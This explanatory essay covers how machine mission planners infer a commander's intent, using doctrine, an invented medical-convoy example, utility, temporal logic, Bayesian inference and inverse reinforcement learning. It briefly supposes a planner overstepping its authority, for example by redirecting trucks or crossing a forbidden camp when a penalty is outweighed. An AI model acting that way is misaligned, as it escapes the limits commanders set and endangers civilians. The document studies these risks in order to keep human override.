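# How machines infer a commander's intent for mission planning, and how people keep the power to override them

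## What commander's intent is, and what changes when a machine plans from it

Commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The commander, who sets that purpose and is accountable for the mission, writes it so that subordinates can keep working toward the right result when the plan no longer fits the situation. Armies developed the idea for human officers, but engineers now want to give such statements to machine planners, software that turns goals and limits into a sequence of actions. The software then has to infer what the commander wants from a few lines of text and any other information it has. It will sometimes infer wrongly, so people need a working override that lets them stop, pause or redirect it, or take over.

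*ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command and control, follows joint doctrine in defining commander's intent as an expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation, tied to what the next commander up is trying to do. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, for the force itself, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. The manual adds an optional third part, key tasks, which are things the force as a whole, rather than any one unit, must do to reach the end state, such as holding a piece of ground. All of this should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember without looking at the order.

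Other forces divide the statement slightly differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian version, which consists of purpose, method and end state. The method gives a planner more guidance, but it is also the part most likely to go out of date. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* describes the purpose as lasting, while the tasks may change as the situation develops.

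### Orders, courses of action and mission command

An order is any communication that passes down instructions from a superior, and the intent is one short part of it. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that others drafted his operation orders except for the paragraph on his intention, which he wrote himself.

Before issuing an order, a commander usually chooses between courses of action, which are candidate plans for the same mission. Under the US Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual since replaced by later ones, the staff analyses the mission, then develops, analyses and compares courses of action. It writes the orders only after the commander has approved one. The commander's intent guides that choice and, once the operation is under way, sets how far subordinates may go on their own initiative.

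Under mission command, the command style most Western armies say they follow, the superior says what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The style descends from *Auftragstaktik* ("mission-type tactics"), which Prussian officers developed in the decades after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that commanders could not rely on any plan past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so the officer on the spot had to be free to decide.

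The US Army uses Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of 4 April 1864 as its model of commander's intent. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and get as far as he could into enemy country, left him "free to execute it in your own way", and asked to see his plan early. Sherman sent one six days later, restating Grant's purpose in his own words. Even under mission command, how much freedom a subordinate has depends on the task. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing and tight control, while the ground manoeuvre that follows needs much less of either.

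Commanders state their intent because orders fail when circumstances change. If the enemy does something unexpected, supplies run down too fast or a route is impassable, a subordinate who knows only the task is stuck, while one who also knows its purpose can look for another way to achieve it. The American paratroopers who jumped over Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943 had orders to make two airborne assaults and form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications lines, blocked roads and attacked the nearest enemy positions, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

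The Army tells that story to praise initiative, but initiative can also go wrong. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles of Prussia attacked early, on his own judgment, and came close to disaster before a second Prussian army arrived.

US Army doctrine tries to set bounds on when subordinates depart from their orders. They follow the orders until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they report and recommend a new course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to close, they must depart from the orders, and when in doubt they should act, provided they can do so within the intent. That last default assumes a trained officer, and it is much less obvious that anyone should build it into a machine.

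### The bridge, the ford and the convoy

In an invented example with no weapons, a medical convoy has to reach a hospital before dark, at 18:00. The commander orders two uncrewed aircraft to survey the north bridge by 16:00 so that the convoy can get through in time. The aircraft may not fly over a camp for displaced people. The aircraft find the bridge destroyed. There is a ford to the south, which the commander didn't mention in the order.

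A planner that follows the order to the letter will photograph the wreckage, deliver the pictures before 16:00, mark the task complete and fly both aircraft home. A slightly different program might mark the task impossible, because there is no bridge to survey, and turn the aircraft back sooner. Either way, the convoy has no route and about two hours of daylight left.

To serve the intent, the planner has to go back to the purpose stated after "so that". It reports the destroyed bridge at once and looks for another way to get the convoy across in daylight, most obviously the ford. It proposes sending one aircraft there, by a path around the camp, while the other stays where it can relay the signal. The commander decides if they answer. If the link is down, the planner has to judge, as a lieutenant would, whether the commander would want it to check the ford without being asked.

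Here it probably does, since looking takes little effort and commits nobody. But the order may not mention the ford because the commander did not know about it, or because the commander knew that the banks were mined or that another unit was using the crossing. A planner can also err in the other direction. If its only goal were the convoy's arrival by 18:00, it might cut straight across the camp, or start redirecting the trucks, which it has no authority to do.

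Holder (2017), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, also distinguishes robots that understand intent from those that only carry out the commands they receive. By Holder's test, a robot understands intent if it can adapt to a changing situation in pursuit of the purpose.

### What a human subordinate brings

A lieutenant with the same order would bring a good deal that is not written in it. Officers learn a common doctrine and a common professional language, and US Army doctrine tells commanders to leave out of a mission order anything that standing procedures cover or that the force already understands. The order is therefore incomplete on purpose. Holder concludes from research on human teams that an intent statement alone is not enough for people and will not be enough for robots in most tasks. That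 leaves open how much more a robot needs, and whether to supply it with the order or load it beforehand. (Human officers often misread intent too, even with the shared background.)

The lieutenant also has the common sense to know that the convoy needs a crossing, not photographs, and that people in a camp may mistake a low aircraft for an attack. Current language models have a lot of this kind of knowledge, but their performance is uneven in ways that are hard to predict from outside. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives an example from published test results: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen a lieutenant do hard tasks can reasonably assume the lieutenant can do easy ones, but it is unsafe to assume the same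 of a machine.

Accountability is the hardest of the three to replace. Under US Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and the subordinate still answers to the commander for how that authority is used. Nichols, who runs dozens of software agents at home as a hobby and wants the Pentagon to command agents as subordinates, accepts that ordering an agent into a position does not make it answerable, so the commander has to own all of the risk. A lieutenant thinking about the ford expects to explain the decision afterwards, which shapes the choice. A machine planner lacks that restraint and has only the limits its designers built in and a supervisor, who watches it carry out the mission and can intervene.

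Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer "human command" to the more usual "human control" as the standard for such systems, go through the principles of mission command and report which of them can apply to a machine, drawing on earlier ratings:

| Principle of mission command | Applies to machines? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
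| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Competence | Yes |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |

Machines fail on trust because trust must be mutual, and a machine cannot have confidence in a commander. The "yes and no" entries depend on context, since simple tasks are easier for a machine than broad missions full of implied actions. The "yes" for risk acceptance looks generous. It is based on machines' ability to quantify a risk and choose a course of action accordingly, but in the doctrine, accepting a risk also means taking responsibility for the result, which a machine cannot do.

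### Goals, constraints, probability and utility

To plan from an intent, software needs it in a form that lets it compare plans. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, here the convoy being at the hospital before 18:00. Surveying the bridge is also a goal, but only because the first goal seemed to depend on it. A constraint is a limit that no acceptable plan may break, such as the ban on flying over the camp. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, used only to compare outcomes.

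The last two are multiplied together. Suppose the commander values a daylight arrival at 100, holding the convoy until morning at 40, and a convoy stuck in the river after dark at 0. Suppose also that the ford has a 0.6 chance of being passable.

- Sending the convoy to the ford unsurveyed gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.
- Holding it until morning gives 40.
- Surveying first, then going if the ford is passable and holding if it is not, gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

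These totals are expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. The survey is worth 16 points more than the best choice without it, if it is accurate and leaves enough daylight to drive.

The camp is not in the sum because the ban on flying over it is a constraint, which removes plans before they are scored. If the straight line from the bridge to the ford crosses the camp, the aircraft go around it. Had the designers made the overflight a 10-point penalty instead, the planner would have sent the aircraft over the camp whenever the detour threatened to use up the daylight, because the 16 points at stake outweigh the penalty.

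The 0.6 is an estimate about the river, while the utilities are estimates of what the commander values. Predictions of what an enemy or a bystander will do are the same kind of estimate as the 0.6. Whether an armed group will fire on an aircraft near the ford, for example, affects the chance of success but not what the commander would count as success. Software may infer the aims of both an enemy and a commander by reasoning backwards from what they do to what they want. But an enemy hides its purpose and may fake one, whereas a commander wants the machine to understand and can usually answer a question.

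Hepworth and colleagues likewise treat the thinking adversary as a separate factor, one of several that distinguish military from civilian robotics. The two problems occur together when the enemy jams the link and the machine can no longer request clarification. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) discusses intent for uncrewed systems under such degraded communications.

### The working cycle

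The work has six steps, from the commander's first sentence to the last chance to stop the aircraft, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | What happens | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| State the intent | The commander sets down the purpose, the end state and the limits | The order says "survey the bridge" and leaves out the convoy |
| Infer what is unsaid | The machine estimates what the commander would want where the order is silent | It reads silence about the ford as a ban |
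| Plan | The planner builds and compares courses of action | It picks one that meets the wording and is no use to the convoy |
| Authorise | A person, or a rule that a person set in advance, lets the plan go ahead | The supervisor approves the flight to the ford without noticing that it crosses the camp |
| Execute | The aircraft carry out the plan and watch for changes | They keep to the plan after its assumptions have failed |
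| Intervene | The supervisor stops, redirects or takes over the aircraft | The command to turn back arrives when the aircraft is already over the camp |

In practice the steps repeat. When the aircraft discover the destroyed bridge during execution, the planner has to infer the intent again, with less time than before. Errors in one step also carry into the next. A planner that has inferred the wrong purpose can produce a plan that passes every check against that purpose, and the supervisor who approves it sees nothing wrong.

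Lack of time most affects authorising and intervening, the steps that most need a person in the moment. The foreword to the US Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave forces less time to decide, but it also insists that war remains a human contest in which judgment matters. An army that accepts both points has to settle before the aircraft take off which decisions will wait for a person.

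## Writing intent in a form a machine can plan from

In a field experiment Shattuck reported in 2000, officers who shared a doctrine and a headquarters misread each other's intent about half the time. Holder draws on that experiment to work out what a robot would need.

Four active-duty US Army battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with its own statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders and brief them back. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports per battalion. In one, events stopped the companies from completing their mission, but the battalion commander's larger objective could still be achieved. In the other, the companies had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders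 described what they expected each company commander to do, the company commanders described what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged the answers.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses (53%) as matching their intent, which is a generous count. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by coincidence. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, 11 of 32 (34%) matched.

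The officers had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between that time and the number of matches, though 16 officers are too few to rule one out. The intent statements held enough information to answer both reports. The officers who matched generally referred to the statement, and those who missed generally did not. A machine planner will always consult it. But some of the mismatches arose because the two officers defined a term such as "delay" differently, and software can make that mistake just as easily.

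Intent statements vary widely. Holder also cites Klein, who collected 97 of them in the early 1990s. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, mostly between 76 and 200, and many ignored doctrine on structure and content. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center wrote a long statement that mostly described method, with a job for each unit. When a subordinate later asked what mattered, the commander gave what would have been a better intent statement, naming one task in a couple of sentences and explaining that another unit could not get through unless that task went right.

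*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law enforcement task. Some statements prescribed actions, while others gave the values for choosing between actions, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The leader and subordinates then ranked the same courses of action, and the researchers measured how well the rankings agreed. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the rankings agreed more if the statement gave values. This is encouraging for machine planning, because software can store and apply a priority more easily than it can infer the reason behind a prescribed action.

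### How much the machine has to interpret

How much a commander has to write down depends on how much the machine must work out. Holder sorts robot behaviour into seven types, ranked mainly by how much interpretation and background knowledge each needs. At the low end, a soldier tells the robot to carry an object from one point to another, and the robot chooses only its path. In the middle, a soldier asks the robot to clear a route before the unit departs, and the robot has to decide which windows, roofs and alleys to look at and how sure to be before moving on. At the high end, the robot receives a role and an end state, works without regular human input and picks whichever task would help most.

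The types in between include resolving vague references ("behind the parked car"), meeting conditions such as "covertly", changing the task when the situation changes, and serving several people at once. Holder acknowledges that a lower-ranked type may be harder in practice than a higher-ranked one. Holder also argues that only instructions of the fourth type, the route clearance, and above leave enough open to test whether a robot has grasped the intent.

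"Fly to the north bridge and photograph it" is a basic command, the first type. "Find out whether the convoy can cross" is the fourth type, and heading for the ford after finding the bridge destroyed is the fifth. To carry out the basic command, the aircraft need a list of possible commands, a route and a map. To switch to the ford, they also need the end state, an order of priority among tasks and a way to tell that the old task no longer helps. Someone has to supply all of this in a form the planner can use.

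### Goals, constraints and priorities

The simplest way to write intent for a machine is as a goal with a list of constraints. A planner can use these to reject any plan that misses the goal or breaks a constraint, but not to rank the plans that remain.

A bare list also doesn't show when an instruction stops applying. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes a format for factory systems with four parts: goals, abstract solutions (strategies that don't specify the equipment), requirements that must hold, and the context in which the intention is valid. Each part is an entry in an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of things and their relations, so the software does not have to interpret free text. For the convoy, the context of "Survey the north bridge" would specify that the bridge is still standing, and a planner that can check this could detect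 when the instruction has lapsed.

Someone also has to decide how the format handles what an order leaves unstated. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for military planning software, separates specified tasks from inferred ones. Software can pull the specified tasks from the higher unit's order, while a commander adds the inferred ones on their own judgment because the mission needs them. Looking at the ford is an inferred task, so a list drawn only from the order's text would leave it out.

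*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft rendezvous, uses a language model to turn the operator's command into a structured record. The system gives unstated preferences and hard constraints default values. It leaves behaviours, durations and waypoints visibly marked as blank unless the command directly supports an entry. Later modules fill the blanks, and the system accepts the result only after a trajectory calculation shows that it is feasible and safe. Marked blanks are better for a commander than defaults, because a default limit looks exactly like one the commander chose.

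The planner needs priorities to choose between acceptable plans, and these can be weights or ranks. The utilities of 100, 40 and 0 for the convoy's possible outcomes are weights. They let the planner trade any outcome against any other, but few commanders could defend the figure of 40, and a different one might change the plan. Ranks are easier to give, but under a strict ranking the planner would accept any loss on the second priority for the smallest gain on the first.

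Commanders can qualify a ranking of priorities with thresholds. In a fictional casualty evacuation by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed within the time allowed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the journey, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a recommendation, but the message does not get through and it takes the detour anyway. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, but it also shows a gap in the order, which did not say what to do if no answer came. An advance control directive, a bounded action approved beforehand for such a case, could have filled that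 gap.

### Operationalized Intent

Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, combines two lists in a framework for crews who work with several software agents. The first ranks quality goals, which describe how to carry out a task, such as staying in the air as long as possible or keeping a target in view. The second contains execution constraints, each with a status. A constraint is "normal" when it is not limiting the software, "enforced" when it is, and "overridden" when the operator has told the software to ignore it. Designers settle the entries in advance, and only the ranking and the statuses change during a mission.

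The operator can override soft constraints but not hard ones. A rule against descending below the minimum safe altitude has to be soft, because otherwise the aircraft could never land.

A quality goal must be something that at least one agent can act on, that operators can tell apart from the other goals, and that the software may sacrifice when something else matters more. "Operate safely" fails the last test because nobody would agree to sacrifice it, and it is also too vague to compute. Schneider splits it into a constraint that forbids operation beyond critical thresholds and a quality goal of staying within the normal range. The aircraft then usually stays away from the thresholds but can approach them for a good reason. "Be careful around the camp" could be split similarly into a ban on flying over it and a preference for keeping further away.

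Schneider tested a list of nine quality goals on seven experienced drone operators, four of them pilots, in a simulator. The operators flew three missions that began as surveillance and became combat support, with disturbances such as a generator failure or a lost link. At set points, the experimenter paused the simulation and asked the operator to rank the nine goals.

To compare two rankings, Schneider added up how many places each goal had moved and divided the total by 40, the maximum for nine goals. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for complete disagreement. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.05, swapping the top and bottom goals gives 0.4, and two random rankings average about 0.67. In the second mission, every operator's ranking changed by more than 0.2 between some pauses and by 0.1 or less between others. Schneider concluded that priorities shift with the situation, and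 that operators in similar situations rank goals similarly enough for one model to work for everyone in the same role.

The evidence for that is weak, because it rests on seven people and on thresholds that Schneider chose as rules of thumb. The study is still useful to anyone writing such a list, because it showed that operators ranked "maximize mission effects" high almost throughout, so its position gave the software little information about what had changed.

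Operationalized Intent deliberately leaves out what to do and why. Schneider expects the operator to direct the tasks and considers the reasons mostly irrelevant to the software agents of the time. But in the convoy example, the planner needed the reason. Without it, a planner with a perfect set of quality goals would still photograph the wreckage of the bridge, on time and with fuel left over.

### Temporal logic

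None of these forms handles order and timing well, and missions are full of both. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about a sequence of moments. Its most common version in robotics, according to surveys that *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites, is linear temporal logic. Four of its symbols are enough for most purposes:

- G *p* means that *p* is true at every moment from now on.
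- F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true.
- ¬ *p* means that *p* is false.

People can misjudge what even a short formula allows. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, describe a robot that should visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and": at some point the robot is in the kitchen, and at that point or later it is in the office. Every correct visit satisfies this formula, but so does a visit to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. To rule that out, the expert must add (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

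Menghi and colleagues wanted to keep engineers from repeating such mistakes, so they extracted 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and reduced them to 22 reusable patterns with ready-made formulas. The patterns could express 1,154 of the 1,251 existing specifications they tried. NASA's FRET tool similarly generates formulas from requirements written in restricted English.

Linear temporal logic can specify the order of events but not when they happen, so it cannot express "by 18:00". Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities such as altitude. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes it as a well-established way to specify machines that act in the physical world. Signal temporal logic can also measure the margin by which a plan meets a requirement. If an aircraft must stay above 100 metres, a flight whose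 lowest altitude is 101 metres complies with a margin of 1 metre, and one whose lowest altitude is 180 metres complies with a margin of 80. *SPECOLA* (2026) uses such margins to compare simulated robots that succeed equally often but behave differently.

A formula can still only show whether a plan complies, or by how much it complies or falls short. It cannot express that the commander would rather arrive late than lose a truck unless someone adds weights or ranks. It also cannot express the purpose of a mission, except as an end state that someone writes in as a goal.

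Engineers often defend formulas by saying that people can read and check them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then showed 62 people positions from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. Participants averaged 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They were much better at recognising good specifications than at catching those that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

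Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Siu and colleagues also review earlier studies in which people with some training did fairly well at putting a formula into English. Foreseeing everything a formula permits seems to be a separate and harder skill. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this skill with active learning, a standard classroom method.

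This is a serious problem for a commander, because a bad specification does harm by allowing plans it should rule out, and those are the plans the participants missed. Software that translates prose into formulas does not remove the problem, since a person still has to check the translation.

### The convoy order, line by line

The commander's order for the convoy might come out like this:

| Part | Entry |
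|---|---|
| Goal | The convoy is at the hospital by 18:00 |
| First priority | The convoy arrives with as much daylight to spare as possible |
| Second priority | Both aircraft stay in radio contact |
| Camp constraint | Neither aircraft flies over the camp |
| Crossing constraint | No truck enters a crossing until an aircraft has confirmed that it is passable |
| Authority constraint | Only the commander redirects the convoy |

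The list no longer includes the bridge survey or the 16:00 deadline. Both were means to the goal, and the crossing constraint already requires the planner to survey whatever crossing the trucks will use. This is a good time to check whether the commander needed the pictures by 16:00 for some other reason.

Two of the constraints work well as formulas. The camp constraint is

G ¬over_camp

or, in words, "at every moment of the mission, neither aircraft is over the camp". The crossing constraint is

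(¬in_crossing) W confirmed

or "no truck is in the crossing unless an aircraft has first confirmed that it is passable".

The W is a weaker "until". The ordinary U also requires the confirmation to come eventually. If the aircraft found the ford too deep, they could never confirm it, and with U no plan would satisfy the formula, not even the sensible one of keeping the trucks on the bank. With W, the confirmation may never come, in which case the trucks never enter.

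Without the crossing constraint, the planner responds differently if the aircraft find the bridge destroyed. Its map marks the ford as a crossing, so the planner proposes that the trucks drive straight through the ford while both aircraft stay where they are. On the map, this plan gets the convoy to the hospital by 18:00. Neither aircraft goes near the camp, and the commander still gives the order to the trucks.

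The plan even scores better than the one the commander would want. An aircraft could look at the ford while the trucks were on the road, so a survey would not delay them if the ford proved passable. But suppose the flight would take the aircraft behind a ridge and out of radio contact for a few minutes. The survey would then lower the plan's score on the second priority without raising it on the first, so the planner drops it. The aircraft then don't do their only job, and on the earlier estimate there is a 0.4 chance that the trucks drive into a river they cannot cross.

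A planner with the earlier utilities would have caught this, because surveying first scored higher, but the table has no place for those numbers. The line was missing from the original order too, because no commander would think to tell a lieutenant to check a river's depth before sending ambulances into it.

### Checking for gaps

Someone should check the specification before the aircraft take off, starting with the purpose. One way is to strike out every task and see whether a reader can still tell what the mission is for. With "survey the north bridge" struck from the commander's order, the reader can still see that a convoy must reach a hospital before dark. An order that contained only the survey would fail this check because it gives no purpose.

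The commander needs to test priorities in pairs, imagining a case in which the two conflict and deciding which gives way and how far. For example, the commander might decide whether an aircraft may lose contact for five minutes, or for half an hour, to save the convoy ten minutes. Nine priorities make 36 pairs, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

Differences over terms are harder to spot because each side thinks the word is clear. "Over the camp" might mean directly above the tents, or close enough for people there to hear the engine. A ford that the software classifies as passable for a light truck may stop a loaded ambulance. The commander and the engineers can look for such differences by writing their definitions separately and then comparing them.

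Officers already use a technique that tests all three at once. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes explicit intent, the words of the order, from implicit intent, the expectations behind them. It introduces a pocket card that leads a company commander through a made-up scenario and a series of "what if" questions. Subordinates answer the questions and explain their reasoning. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, two hours of this training improved their shared understanding of the commander's intent.

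A commander can put the same questions to a planner. Winner and colleagues' measure also works here. The commander and the planner each rank the same few courses of action, and any large difference points to something missing from the specification. The commander should rank them before seeing the planner's ranking, since people tend to approve a specification they are shown and may do the same with a finished plan. For the convoy, the commander should ask what happens if the bridge is down, and should include a course of action in which nobody looks at the ford.

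## Inferring intent from what people do

Even a carefully checked specification has gaps, and the commander's choices can help fill them. Suppose the machine planner proposes a fast road along an exposed ridge for the first leg of the convoy's journey, and the commander swaps it for a slower road through a sheltered valley. The commander then makes the same kind of swap on the second leg. The written priorities put an early arrival first and don't mention shelter, so either the list is incomplete or the commander has some other reason for the swaps.

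Software can estimate what the commander wants by assuming that people's choices roughly serve their goals. If it can predict what someone who wanted speed would do, and what someone who wanted safety would do, it can compare both predictions with what the commander did.

### Bayes' rule and noisy choice

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible goal after an observation:

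P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

*g* is a goal and *a* is the action the person took. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the chance that a person with that goal would act that way. P(g | a) is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the action is known. The sum Σ runs over every candidate goal g′, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

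Suppose the planner starts with a probability of 0.5 each for "fastest" and "safest". A commander who wanted the fastest route would make such a swap with probability 0.2, and one who wanted the safest would make it with probability 0.8. After the first swap, the probability of "safest" is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

That result becomes the prior for the second swap, which raises it to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

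The likelihoods usually come from a model in which people are rational but noisy. They tend to choose the better option, and they make more mistakes when the options are close:

P(a | g) = exp(β V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β V(a′, g))

V(a, g) is how much action *a* is worth to someone with goal *g*, and exp, the exponential function, raises the number 2.718... to a power. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. β (beta) sets how reliably people pick the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they almost never make a mistake.

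If the better road is worth one unit more than the other, a β of about 1.39 gives the 0.8 and 0.2 used above. Other values lead to quite different conclusions from the same two swaps:

| β | Chance of picking the better road | Probability of "safest" after two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The calculation also treats the swaps as separate pieces of evidence. If the commander made both because of one report of gunfire in the hills, the second swap adds very little evidence.

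### Plan recognition as planning

The road swaps are easy to score because each involves only two options. More often, an observer sees part of a longer sequence of actions and has to guess where it leads. Much of the earlier software compared the actions with a library of known plans, so it failed when someone did something the library didn't contain.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. The software needs a list of candidate goals and a description of the available actions and their costs. It keeps a goal if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it includes the observed actions in the right order. To check this, it plans for the goal twice, once with the observations added as extra goals and once without. If both plans have the same cost, the goal stays on the list.

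In one example, someone rearranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. After three particular moves, "tray" can still be finished in 14 moves in total, but the other two words would take more, so the observer rules them out.

This works only if the person is perfectly efficient, because one needless detour can eliminate the true goal. In a 2010 follow-up, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal *G*, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and the cheapest plan that does not. Δ (delta) is the first cost minus the second, and the likelihood is

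P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

A negative Δ means that a plan avoiding the observed actions would have had a higher cost for the person, so the likelihood is above one half. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose the supervisor takes manual control of one aircraft at the destroyed bridge and flies it around the west side of the camp. It could be going to the ford or home. The quickest flight to the ford takes 12 minutes around the west side and 14 by any other route, so Δ is −2. The quickest flight home takes 20 minutes around the west side and 15 by any other route, so Δ is 5. With β at 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.73 for the ford and 0.08 for home. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the ford now has a probability of about 0.91, and the planner can send the other aircraft to relay the signal.

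Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including working out a student's activity from movements around a campus and working out a hacker's aim. With an optimal planner and half of the actions visible, the true goal was always among those the method rated most likely. With a tenth of the actions visible, it was among them in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. The result for the blocks is weaker than it sounds, because on average six of the 20 possible words tied for first place.

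The optimal planner needed about 20 to 35 minutes for each blocks problem on the computers of the time. A faster planner that stopped at its first plan took under a minute, but it never ranked the true word first when only a tenth of the actions were visible.

The behaviour in these tests was generated by software, so they show little about how well the method would infer a person's intent. The method also assumes that actions always work and that the observer and the person both know the starting situation completely. If a commander knows that the ford is mined and the planner lacks that information, the planner will infer the wrong intent from the commander's actions.

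### Inverse planning and goals that change

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people themselves infer goals this way. Sixteen participants watched dots move through simple mazes with three marked goals. When the animation paused along the way, they rated how likely each goal was.

The researchers described each maze as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the result and penalty of each action. They used this to calculate how a noisily rational agent would move towards each goal, then applied Bayes' rule to infer the dot's likely goal from its path.

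Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When a dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. The model makes the same inference, because an agent that wanted that goal would probably have taken the shortcut.

Baker and colleagues compared four models. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path first and then judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

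| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whichever goal the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The crude last-move rule did almost as well as the best model because a dot's latest direction usually showed its goal. The rule failed when the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier path could identify the goal.

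The fixed-goal model treats a sudden turn as noise, so a machine planner built on it would treat a commander's change of mind as carelessness and respond too slowly. This is a real risk because the drone operators in Schneider's simulator reordered their priorities during a mission. Letting the goal change fixes this, but the designers must then choose how often to expect changes. If they set the rate too high, the planner infers the goal from the last action alone.

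These correlations measure agreement with human observers, and human observers can be wrong about what someone wants. The officers in Shattuck's experiment often were.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Plan recognition chooses from a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates how much a person values each feature of a situation, such as a minute saved or a mile of open road. It looks for a way of assigning a number to every situation (a reward function) that would explain what the person does in each one (their policy).

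Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) looked for reward functions under which the observed behaviour was the best possible. Many usually qualify, and a reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes all actions equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find this reward efficiently.

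Real people rarely behave in the best possible way, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every path a probability:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

ζ (zeta) is a path, and f(ζ) lists how much of each feature it contains, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. θ (theta) lists the weight of each feature, and θ · f(ζ) multiplies each amount by its weight and adds up the results. Z(θ) is the total of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy-choice model applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

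The software starts with guessed weights, calculates the average amount of each feature they predict, and adjusts the weights until these averages match those in the data. The resulting probability distribution has the highest entropy of the many that would match, so it favours no path more than the data require.

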